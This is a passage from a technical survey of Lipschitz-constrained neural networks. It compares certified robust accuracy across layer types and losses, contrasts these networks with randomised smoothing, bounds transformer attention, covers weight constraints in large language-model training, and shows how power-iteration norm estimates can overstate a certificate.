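f(x) = (d(x, B) − d(x, A))/2

is 1-Lipschitz because each distance is. It is at least D/2 on class A and at most −D/2 on class B, so it certifies every image at radius D/2.

Béthune and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are separated. But this f is the nearest-neighbour rule, which labels new photographs poorly when it compares them pixel by pixel. Separation therefore puts an upper limit on certified accuracy but doesn't provide a way to find a function that also works on unseen images.

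### Orthogonal weights or merely bounded weights

Square orthogonal layers with MaxMin preserve the gradient's norm but can't discard a noisy direction. They can represent even fewer maps if each matrix is built from only a few Householder reflections. Weights whose norm is only bounded can discard a noisy direction, but the gradient along that direction then shrinks by the same factor. If training suppresses a useful direction early, it therefore has trouble restoring it.

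Spectral normalisation allows all singular values to equal 1, but Anil and colleagues found that this rarely happens in practice. They compared it with Björck's iteration, which makes the matrices orthogonal, by estimating the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images with three-layer networks. Higher figures are closer to the true distance:

| Activation | Digits, spectral normalisation | Digits, orthogonal | CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation | CIFAR-10, orthogonal |
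|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
| GroupSort, groups of 9 | 1.70 | 2.31 | 1.41 | 2.23 |

Orthogonal weights helped with every activation, and replacing ReLU with a sorting activation helped with both kinds of weights. But this task favours orthogonality because its ideal function has slope 1 almost everywhere.

Classifiers need to discard information, but they can do so without shrinking what they keep. The image classifier of Prach and Lampert uses square convolutions, but each of its five main blocks ends by dropping half of the channels and passing on the rest at full strength. Training can rotate unwanted directions into the dropped channels, so the network gets much of the freedom of unequal singular values while its gradients stay strong along the directions it keeps.

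### What a contracting state forgets

Contraction also limits a recurrent network's memory. Suppose two runs start in different states and receive the same input. At a contraction rate of 0.9, at most 0.9ᵗ of the initial difference between their states remains after t steps, which is 35% after 10 steps and 0.003% after 100.

If each step of a recurrent network multiplies the difference between two states by at most 0.9, a difference caused by earlier inputs shrinks to at most about 1/38,000 of its original size after 100 steps. Meanwhile, if each new input can move the state by 1, recent inputs together can move it by up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An output layer could magnify the old difference by 38,000 to restore its size, but it would magnify recent inputs and rounding errors equally and increase the Lipschitz bound by the same factor. With 32-bit numbers and states of size about 1, the old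 difference is lost to rounding error after roughly 150 steps.

Rates closer to 1 only delay the loss. Keeping half of a difference for 100 steps requires a rate of at least 0.993, and for 10,000 steps at least 0.99993. Under a constant input, every starting state converges to the same fixed point by Banach's theorem, so a contracting network can't store even one bit indefinitely. Long-term memory requires at least one direction in which the state doesn't contract, such as the directions that DeltaNet's update leaves unchanged.

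## How the methods compare on image classification

Published scores for constrained image classifiers are hard to compare, because the networks differ in size, training time, loss function and training data as well as in the constraint. Prach and colleagues removed most of these differences. They built seven types of layer into the same convolutional design and trained each network with the same optimiser and loss, for the same time, on a single A100 graphics processor. This was the fairest comparison available when the results came out in late 2023.

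### Seven layers with equal training time

The comparison covered the orthogonal convolutions BCOP, SOC, Cayley and LOT, the rescaled layer AOL, and the residual layers CPL and SLL. The networks came in four sizes, from 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, and all used MaxMin activations. They trained for up to 24 hours on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. For each combination, 16 trial runs determined the learning rate and weight decay.

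The main measure was certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This radius allows one colour value of one pixel to change by 36 brightness levels out of 255, or every colour value in a 32 × 32 image to change by about 0.65 of a level.

A constrained layer must both process the images and compute its weights from the free parameters. The work an ordinary convolution does is proportional to the number of images, the number of pixels, the area of the kernel and the square of the number of channels. AOL and BCOP need the same amount of work to process images. CPL and SLL need two convolutions, and SOC needs five in training. Cayley and LOT operate in the frequency domain, so the size of the kernel doesn't affect the amount of work.

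The work needed to compute the weights doesn't depend on batch size. For every layer except CPL and SOC, it grows with the cube of the number of channels, and for Cayley and LOT it also grows with the number of pixels. The methods differ even more in memory. For 64 channels and 32 × 32 images, the formulas of Prach and colleagues give about 168 million stored numbers for LOT's weight computation and about 184,000 for AOL's. The largest LOT network didn't fit into 80 GB of memory.

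The table gives the best certified accuracy among the four sizes after 24 hours, in percent:

| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Work per image after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | About 12 convolutions |
| CPL | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 2 convolutions |
| LOT | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | Fourier transforms |
| SLL | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 2 convolutions |
| AOL | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 1 convolution |
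| BCOP | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 1 convolution |
| Cayley | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | Fourier transforms |

Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall, because it combines high accuracy with low memory use and trains only slightly slower than an ordinary convolution. They suggest SOC, which takes about three times as long per pass through the data, when computing power is plentiful and speed isn't critical. For applications that need fast predictions, they suggest AOL or BCOP, which add no computation after training. Of these two, AOL looks like the better choice, since it trains faster and is nearly four points ahead on Tiny-ImageNet. CPL is sensitive to the starting weights, however, and one CPL network failed on CIFAR-100 with numerical errors.

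Because training time was fixed, the ranking partly reflects speed. Slow layers and large networks complete fewer passes over the data. LOT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 64.6% to 58.7% between the second and third network sizes. The results therefore show what a layer can achieve in one day on one processor, which may differ from what it can achieve with enough training.

### BRONet and LipNeXt

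Later work used longer training, different losses and larger networks. An important starting point was LiResNet, a residual network with ordinary convolutions. Its training estimates each layer's Lipschitz constant by power iteration and uses the estimates in the loss to keep the product bound low. BRONet, by Lai and colleagues, uses block reflectors, keeps much of LiResNet's design and trains for 800 passes over the CIFAR datasets. LipNeXt, by Hu and colleagues, replaces convolutions with pixel shifts and orthogonal matrices.

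All the networks in this table trained without generated images. Accuracy is in percent, and the radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255:

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| | LiResNet | 83M | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| | BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| | LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
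| | LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | AOL | 136M | 43.7 | 33.7 | 26.3 | 20.7 |
| | LiResNet | 83M | 53.0 | 40.2 | 28.3 | 19.2 |
| | BRONet | 68M | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| | LipNeXt | 64M | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LiResNet | 133M | 40.9 | 26.2 | 15.7 | 8.9 |
| | BRONet | 75M | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
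| | LipNeXt | 64M | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 98M | 47.3 | 35.3 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
| | BRONet | 86M | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| | LipNeXt | 1B | 55.9 | 40.3 | – | – |
| | LipNeXt | 2B | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

LipNeXt has the best results nearly everywhere. It is the newest classifier of this kind that Brau and colleagues discuss in their October 2026 tutorial. Hu and colleagues report that it beats earlier work on ImageNet by 3 points at a radius of 0.14. But when Lai and colleagues added two million generated images to BRONet's training data, its certified accuracy rose to 40.7%. That is only half a point below the largest LipNeXt, which has about 23 times as many parameters and used no generated images.

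LipNeXt's clearest advantage is speed. On eight H100 processors, its billion-parameter version takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while BRONet takes 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters. LipNeXt needs only shifts and matrix products with 16-bit numbers, whereas BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy, which may be higher than the figures in the table. Lai and colleagues tested a smaller BRONet on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. At a radius of 0.42, the network still classified 62.6% of the images correctly, while only 40.4% were certified, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

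### Changing only the layer

Lai and colleagues also tested how much the layer type matters when the training recipe stays the same. They took the LiResNet design, trained it with their own loss and with generated images, and replaced only the convolutions in its main part, the backbone:

| Backbone layer | Backbone layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 0.14 | CIFAR-10, 0.42 | CIFAR-100, 0.14 |
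|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block reflector | 12 | 68M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 | 49.1 |
| SOC | 12 | 83M | 86.6 | 78.2 | 54.1 | 48.9 |
| Ordinary, bound controlled by the loss | 12 | 83M | 86.7 | 78.1 | 54.2 | 48.9 |
| Cayley | 6 | 68M | 86.7 | 77.7 | 54.3 | 48.7 |
| SLL | 12 | 83M | 85.6 | 76.8 | 53.3 | 47.6 |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68M | 85.4 | 76.6 | 53.3 | 47.4 |
| LOT | 2 | 59M | 85.7 | 76.4 | 52.2 | 47.6 |

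At a radius of 0.14, the best and worst layers differ by less than two points on both datasets, compared with four or five points in the experiments with equal training time. Cayley came last on CIFAR-10 in the equal-time experiments but is within 0.6 points of the best layer here, so its earlier result probably had more to do with slow training than with the functions it can represent. Ordinary convolutions do about as well as any exact construction.

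This test may understate the differences, because most of the network stayed the same. The backbone's twelve 3 × 3 convolutions with 512 channels have about 28 million weights, so about 55 million of the 83 million parameters lie outside it. That would also explain why LOT lost so little with only two backbone layers, the most that fit in memory.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Lai and colleagues compared block reflectors, SOC and LOT in LipConvNet, a small network that consists almost entirely of orthogonal convolutions. With ten layers and the widest setting, certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 at a radius of 0.14 was 36.7% for block reflectors, 36.1% for LOT and 35.5% for SOC. The layers differed far more in computing time. Compared with block reflectors, LOT took nearly five times as long to train, and SOC took about eight times as long to make predictions.

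### Losses that ask for a margin

A 1-Lipschitz network certifies an image at radius ε when its margin M exceeds √2·ε. Ordinary cross-entropy doesn't aim for any particular margin. The usual remedy is to subtract an offset m from the score of the correct class during training, so that the network has to win by more than m to get a low loss. Prach and Lampert added a temperature t that divides the scores. With two classes, the loss is

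t·log(1 + e^((m − M)/t)).

As t approaches zero, the loss becomes max(0, m − M), which is zero for every image whose margin is larger than m. With a larger t, such images still contribute. Prach and colleagues used t = 0.25 and m = 0.4, twice the margin needed for a radius of 0.14. With these settings, an image misclassified by a margin of 0.5 gets about 12 times the gradient weight of one classified correctly by a margin of 1. With t = 1, it gets only twice the weight. A large t therefore favours wide margins, as a small τ did in the previous section, where the temperature multiplied the scores.

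GloRo, by Leino and colleagues, builds certification into the classification task by adding an extra class. The extra class's score is the runner-up class's score plus √2·Lε, where L is the network's Lipschitz bound. The predicted class outscores the extra class exactly when the certificate holds at radius ε, so training with ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes, including the extra one, encourages certified predictions. EMMA, the loss used for LiResNet and LipNeXt, adjusts the added offset for each image and rival class, so that training encourages a large margin mainly against classes whose scores are close to the top score.

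Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network can't give every image a wide margin. Their logit annealing loss therefore reduces the reward for margins that are already wide. If p is the probability that the network gives the correct class after subtracting the offset, the loss is

−T(1 − p)⁵ log p,

with temperature T = 0.75 and an offset of 2. In a two-class problem, the factor (1 − p)⁵ falls from 0.71 at a margin of 0 to 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.03 at a margin of 2.

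Lai and colleagues measured how much each of their changes to LiResNet helped on ImageNet. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 rose from 35.3% to 36.6% with the new loss, to 37.1% with a pooling layer that preserves length, and to 37.6% with a new orthogonal layer built from block reflectors. The loss therefore accounts for more than half of the improvement, and the orthogonal layer for about a fifth.

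The benefit of logit annealing depends on the loss it replaces. In a ten-layer LipConvNet on CIFAR-10, replacing plain cross-entropy with logit annealing raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 from 29.2% to 32.6%. In the smaller BRONet, replacing EMMA with logit annealing lowered certified accuracy at that radius from 42.7% to 40.7%, although accuracy at 0.14 rose slightly. Part of the gain over plain cross-entropy may therefore come simply from having an offset.

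### Why AOL leads at the largest radius

On CIFAR-10, AOL certifies 49.0% of images at a radius of 0.42, more than any other network trained without generated images. But its clean accuracy is only 71.6%, while the larger LipNeXt reaches 85.0%. AOL certifies 68% of its correct predictions at this radius, compared with 51% for LipNeXt.

AOL's pattern of higher certified accuracy at large radii and lower clean accuracy is probably due more to its loss than to its layer. Prach and Lampert introduced this loss, which has an offset and a temperature, in the same paper as AOL to certify large radii. Brau and colleagues note that a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy.

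SLL, which uses AOL's row sums, provides some indirect evidence about AOL's layer. In its published version, SLL certified 47.1% of CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.42, while LiResNet certified 42.9%. But when Lai and colleagues trained both kinds of layer with the same recipe, SLL was 0.9 points behind LiResNet's ordinary convolutions. They didn't include AOL, so its layer could still have an advantage of its own.

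### Generated images and larger networks

Generated images made a much larger difference than the choice of layer. Lai and colleagues added four million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They added one million for CIFAR-100 and two million for ImageNet. The table shows how many percentage points BRONet gained:

| Dataset | Clean | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
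|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

On the CIFAR datasets, each training step also processed four times as many images, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

These gains probably won't continue at the same rate. Brau and colleagues cite a finding by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. The four million generated images are more than six doublings, so by that rule they should have added about 30 points. They actually added 8 to 12 points, depending on the radius.

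Larger networks need the extra data from generated images. Without it, quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters on CIFAR-10 raised certified accuracy by 2 points at a radius of 0.14 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 0.42. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, doubling the parameters from 256 to 512 million raised certified accuracy at every radius, including from 79.2% to 81.7% at 0.14 and from 54.9% to 55.8% at 0.42. Accuracy on clean images rose from 88.2% to 92.7%.

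ImageNet has enough images for larger networks to improve accuracy without adding generated ones. Hu and colleagues varied the width of a 32-layer LipNeXt on 400 ImageNet classes. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% at width 1,024 to 26.2% at 2,048 and 30.0% at 4,096, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers stopped helping after about 64.

### Randomised smoothing on ImageNet

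*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the two leading approaches for perturbations measured in Euclidean distance. Smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p, the prediction can't change within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

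This is also a Lipschitz certificate. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any classifier. The bound comes from the noise, so the classifier needs no constraint and can be any large pretrained network.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, made good use of this freedom. They removed the noise from each copy with a diffusion model and passed the result to a standard classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ordinary images. They trained neither network themselves. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, smoothing is far ahead:

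| Method | Extra training data | Clean | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 51M parameters | No | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2B parameters | No | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues (2019) | No | 57.0% | 37.0% |
| Smoothing, best earlier result | No | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model | Yes | 77.1% | 54.3% |

The result in the last row benefits from extra training data, but smoothing without it still certifies about twice as many images as LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for this radius, so its clean accuracy is 16 points lower than in the earlier table.

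Smoothing also certifies more images at smaller radii. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of the images at a radius of 0.5, while the best LipNeXt model certified 55.8% at a smaller radius of 0.42. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports further improvements on both datasets from training the classifier on images where the diffusion model has estimated the noise incorrectly.

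The guarantee is weaker, however, because the program can only estimate p from a sample, which always leaves some risk of error. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of 3.2σ. The certificate still has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which Hu and colleagues consider unacceptable for security-critical uses. They add that lowering the risk would take many more samples. But when the vote is unanimous, reducing the risk to one in a million with the same 10,000 samples only shrinks the radius to 3.0σ.

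Computation is the more serious drawback. A Lipschitz network needs one pass to certify an image, while Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 passes for each ImageNet image and 100,000 for each CIFAR-10 image. Their CIFAR-10 system processed 825 images per second, so one certificate took about two minutes and the full test set of 10,000 images took about two weeks on one processor. On ImageNet they certified a random sample of 1,000 images, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certified only 250. Samples of this size give a sampling error of a few percentage points, too little to explain the gap to LipNeXt. Taking minutes per image is too slow for a system that has to certify every camera frame as it arrives, so a Lipschitz network is the more practical choice there despite its lower accuracy.

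## Constraining transformers

A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, alternates attention blocks with small feedforward networks (MLPs). The methods above can bound the Lipschitz constant of the MLPs, but attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, however small its weights are.

### Why bounded weights don't bound attention

Attention takes a list of N vectors, one for each token. Three weight matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The score of token j for token i is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by √d, where d is the dimension of the query. A softmax turns the scores for token i into positive weights Pᵢⱼ that add to 1, and the output for token i is the weighted average of the values.

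Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this function isn't Lipschitz in any p-norm. The case of one-dimensional vectors shows why. If every weight matrix is the number 1, the output for token 1 is Σ P₁ⱼxⱼ, with P₁ⱼ proportional to e^(x₁xⱼ). At x₁ = 0, all the scores are zero, and the derivative of the output with respect to x₁ is

1/N + the variance of x₁, …, x_N.

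The variance is 67 for the inputs 0, 10 and −10, and 6,667 for 0, 100 and −100. The derivative grows with the square of the input because the input affects both the attention scores and the values they weight. Smaller weights only multiply the variance by a smaller constant, and adding biases to the queries and keys doesn't help either.

On a bounded set of inputs, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant that depends on the size of the set. Most transformers bound the inputs with layer norm, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In *LipsFormer*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that layer norm isn't Lipschitz, because its derivative goes to infinity as the standard deviation goes to zero. Kim and colleagues state that it is. Both can be right, because implementations usually add a small number ε to the variance, which makes the steepest slope finite.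 That slope is 1/√ε, or about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵, which is too large to be much use as a bound.

### Distance-based attention

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key. Distant tokens then get exponentially small weights, so they add almost nothing to the variance. For the inputs 0, 10 and −10, the derivative falls from 67 to about 1. The proof requires queries and keys to share one weight matrix.

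The resulting bound still grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as log N in the maximum norm and √N·log N in the Euclidean norm. With 1,024 tokens, 64-dimensional queries and weight norms of 1, the Euclidean bound for a single attention head is about 75. Making attention contractive requires dividing its output by such a bound.

The table gives the test loss for predicting the next character of Penn Treebank text with a fixed learning rate. Only the attention layers in the last column are contractive, and the MLP blocks are unconstrained:

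| Layers | Dot product | Distance | Distance, contractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 4 | 1.032 | 1.040 | 1.135 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | Failed | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | Failed | 1.027 | 1.029 |

Distance-based attention lowers accuracy only slightly and allows deeper networks. Contractive attention lowers accuracy much more, since it needed 16 layers to match four layers of ordinary attention.

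### LipsFormer

Qi and colleagues changed four parts of an image transformer:

- Attention uses cosine similarity. It divides each query, key and value by √(‖·‖² + ε), so large inputs no longer produce large scores.
- CenterNorm replaces layer norm. It subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.
- Each residual connection computes x + αf(x) with a small trainable α.
- Each weight matrix in the convolutions and MLPs starts with spectral norm 1.

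If a network has M residual blocks, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most κ, and α = 1/M, the whole network's constant is at most (1 + κ/M)^M, which is below e^κ. For κ = 1, this limit is about 2.7 at any depth. But the bound that Qi and colleagues prove for attention is far above 1. Its largest term is 2N(N − 1)ντ‖W_K‖/√ε, where W_K is the key matrix and τ and ν scale the scores and the output. With 128 tokens, τ = 12, ν = 1, ε = 10⁻⁶ and a weight norm of 1, this term is about 390 million. The weights and α are unconstrained after training starts, so even this bound can grow.

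LipsFormer is better supported as a way to stabilise training. It trained without warm-up, the usual gradual increase in the learning rate. Restoring layer norm prevented convergence, and restoring dot-product attention made training diverge. Its smallest version reached 83.5% on ImageNet, compared with 82.7% for CSwin, the transformer it modifies. Some of that gain probably comes from added convolutions, because removing them lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in shorter runs. Starting with spectral norms of 1 gave the same accuracy as a standard initialisation.

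### Seven constraints on small networks

Newhouse and colleagues constrained the weights throughout training. They compared weight decay, decay of only the top singular value, spectral normalisation, projection towards orthogonal matrices, and the soft cap, hard cap and hammer described earlier. Their sweeps covered about 1,600 small MLPs on CIFAR-10 and 800 transformers on Shakespeare's text.

Weight decay and spectral normalisation reached the same loss with a smaller Lipschitz bound under Muon than under AdamW, probably because Muon limits the spectral norm of each update. Of the methods tested with Muon on CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation and the two caps gave the best trade-off. They came within one percentage point of the baseline's accuracy with a smaller Lipschitz bound. With AdamW, only the hammer was competitive, and it doesn't guarantee any limit.

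They also attacked two CIFAR-10 networks with about 45% accuracy on clean images. The one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, and the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. The Muon network kept more of its accuracy as the attack grew stronger. These bounds use the root-mean-square (RMS) norm, which is Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries. With 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, they correspond to Euclidean bounds of about 0.87 and 435. The networks differed in optimiser as well as constraint, and the experiment measured accuracy under attack rather than certified accuracy.

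### From a bound of 10 to a bound of 10²⁶⁴

For transformers, Newhouse and colleagues adopted two changes from earlier work by Large and colleagues. The first divides attention scores by d instead of √d. If queries and keys have RMS norm at most 1, their dot product is at most d, so every score lies between −1 and 1. As a function of the queries, keys and values together, attention then has a Lipschitz constant of at most

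max(1, ‖v‖·max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where the norms are the largest RMS norms of any value, query and key. This equals 1 when none of them exceeds 1. The second change replaces x + f(x) with a weighted average of x and f(x), as in Parseval networks.

A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60% of the characters in Shakespeare's text correctly. Its loss of 1.29 was lower than a published baseline's 1.47, although the baseline used AdamW and may have been poorly tuned.

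The larger test used 145 million parameters and internet text, without layer norm or other common stabilisers. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly:

| Constraint | Weight limit | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | None | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
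| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation, four times the text | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer | At the start only | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |

LipsFormer's figure is probably too low, because Newhouse and colleagues set N to 128, the head dimension, but in the theorem N is the number of tokens. With 1,024 tokens, the bound for each attention layer would be about 64 times as large.

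With a weight limit of 1, every block is 1-Lipschitz, so adding blocks does not raise the bound, and most of the bound of 10 comes from multiplying the final scores by 8. With a limit of 16, two consecutive weight matrices can enlarge a vector by a factor of 256. Each of the 24 blocks contributes only 1/24 of its output, but the constraints still allow activations to grow about 47-fold over each pair of attention and MLP blocks. By the last attention block, activations could have an RMS norm of about 10¹⁸. The attention bound multiplies the size of the values by the size of the queries or keys, so this block alone can contribute a factor of around 10³⁹. The network's bound includes the product of this factor and the bounds of all the other blocks.

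The observed activations were far smaller. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, no entry exceeded 160, so no RMS norm did either. This strongly suggests that the bound is extremely loose for ordinary text, but a single batch can't rule out larger activations on unusual inputs.

### Stable training without a useful certificate

Even a Lipschitz bound of 10 certifies very little here. The model chooses among about 50,000 tokens, and the RMS norm averages over all their scores. Lowering the top score by 2.5 and raising the second-highest by 2.5 closes a margin of 5, but changes the scores by only 0.016 in RMS norm. The certificate therefore covers changes of at most 0.0016 in the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. Two unrelated embeddings of RMS norm 1 differ by about 1.4, so the certificate can't cover replacing even one word.

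Stable training is less demanding than certification because activations and gradients need to stay moderate only on the inputs that occur in training, whereas a certificate has to cover the worst possible input. The 145-million-parameter model trained stably with each weight limit in the table, and the same design diverged without a limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

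### Weight constraints in large language models

Work on larger models mostly aims at stability and constrains only some quantities. MuonClip, which Moonshot AI used to train a trillion-parameter model, constrains the query and key weights to stop attention scores from exploding.

Other methods control the size of each weight matrix. In *Muown*, Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) studied why spectral norms drift upwards under Muon without weight decay. They found that the rows grow longer, while their alignment with one another stays under control. Their optimiser controls row lengths and improved on Muon and AdamW in models with 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters, although limits on row lengths bound the spectral norm only loosely. MuonH instead rescales each matrix to a fixed Frobenius norm after every step, according to *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026).

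Manifold Muon is stricter and keeps the weight matrices themselves semi-orthogonal. Jeremy Bernstein described it in a 2025 post, *Modular manifolds*, without large language-model experiments. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, testing 14 kinds of orthogonality constraint on models with up to 3.1 billion parameters. They divided each matrix into blocks of d rows and made the rows in each block perpendicular to one another. With d = 1, the constraint only separates each row's direction from its length, and the length remains trainable.

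That mildest version was the best all-round choice. At 360 million parameters it had a loss of 2.462, compared with 2.475 for tuned Muon. The table shows how much the loss increased relative to d = 1 when blocks had 32 perpendicular rows:

| Method | 360M parameters | 1.3B | 3.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular rows, trainable lengths | 0.0052 | 0.0019 | 0.0008 |
| Manifold Muon | 0.0355 | 0.0276 | – |

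Larger blocks did worse, and lost flexibility doesn't fully explain why. A second trainable factor in each block restored the freedom that orthogonality removes, but using it throughout the network still gave no consistent advantage over d = 1. These results are fairly strong evidence against forcing singular values to be equal in language models. They provide little evidence about upper limits such as the soft cap, which Hu and colleagues didn't test. The version with d = 1 gives no Lipschitz bound, because the row lengths have no fixed limit.

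### Doubly stochastic mixing in mHC

DeepSeek's manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) bound part of the residual connections instead of the attention or MLP weights. Ordinary residual connections carry one vector per token through the network, while hyper-connections carry several parallel streams and mix them with a small matrix H at each layer before adding the block's output.

These matrices multiply across the network's layers. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 27-billion-parameter model with four streams and unconstrained mixing, the product's largest row or column sum reached nearly 3,000. The loss also jumped around 12,000 steps.

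mHC makes H doubly stochastic, which means that its entries are nonnegative and every row and column adds up to 1. Such a matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices. Those are orthogonal, so H has spectral norm at most 1. H also leaves a vector of equal entries unchanged, so the norm is exactly 1. Products of doubly stochastic matrices are doubly stochastic too, so the bound doesn't grow with depth.

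To compute H, the program makes all entries positive with an exponential and then applies the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. *TBP-mHC* (2026) points out that a finite number of rounds doesn't guarantee a doubly stochastic matrix. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the largest sum in the product was about 1.6 instead of 1, still far below 3,000. With four streams, a weighted average of the 24 permutation matrices would satisfy the constraint without iteration.

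On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the ordinary model scored 43.8%, unconstrained hyper-connections 48.9% and mHC 51.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from the extra streams, and the constraint added stability and two more points. Training took 6.7% longer.

Mixing can also erase differences between streams. Suppose there are two streams and H has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Each layer then preserves the mean of the streams but shrinks their difference to 80% of its previous size. If the blocks add nothing, about 1% of the difference remains after 20 layers. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) proves that the mean of the streams behaves exactly as in an ordinary residual network. *oHC* (2026) instead uses orthogonal mixing matrices, which preserve lengths and so don't shrink differences in this way, but they generally don't preserve the mean.

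The norm of 1 applies only to mixing with a fixed H. mHC computes H from the current streams, so changing the input also changes H, much as it changes the softmax weights in attention. The attention and MLP blocks also have no bound, so mHC doesn't provide a Lipschitz constant for a layer or for the network.

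## How a stated bound can fail in software

A certified Lipschitz bound can be false in software even though the theorem behind it is correct. The theorem is about exact real numbers, but a program rounds its results and stops its iterations early, and it may implement a slightly different layer from the one in the proof.

### A norm estimated from below

Suppose a classifier computes two scores as Wx, where W has rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). The singular values of W are 2 and 1. The input (1, 0) gets scores of 1.5 and −0.5, so the margin is 2 and the certified radius is 2/(√2 × 2), or 0.707. This radius is exact, because the scores are equal on the line x₁ = x₂, which is 0.707 from the input.

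If the program estimates the norm with power iteration starting from (1, 0), one round gives 1.844 instead of 2, which raises the certified radius to 0.767. But the input (0.48, 0.53) is 0.742 away and has scores of 0.455 and 0.555, so the predicted class changes inside that radius. A second round gives 1.988 and a radius of 0.711, which is still too large.

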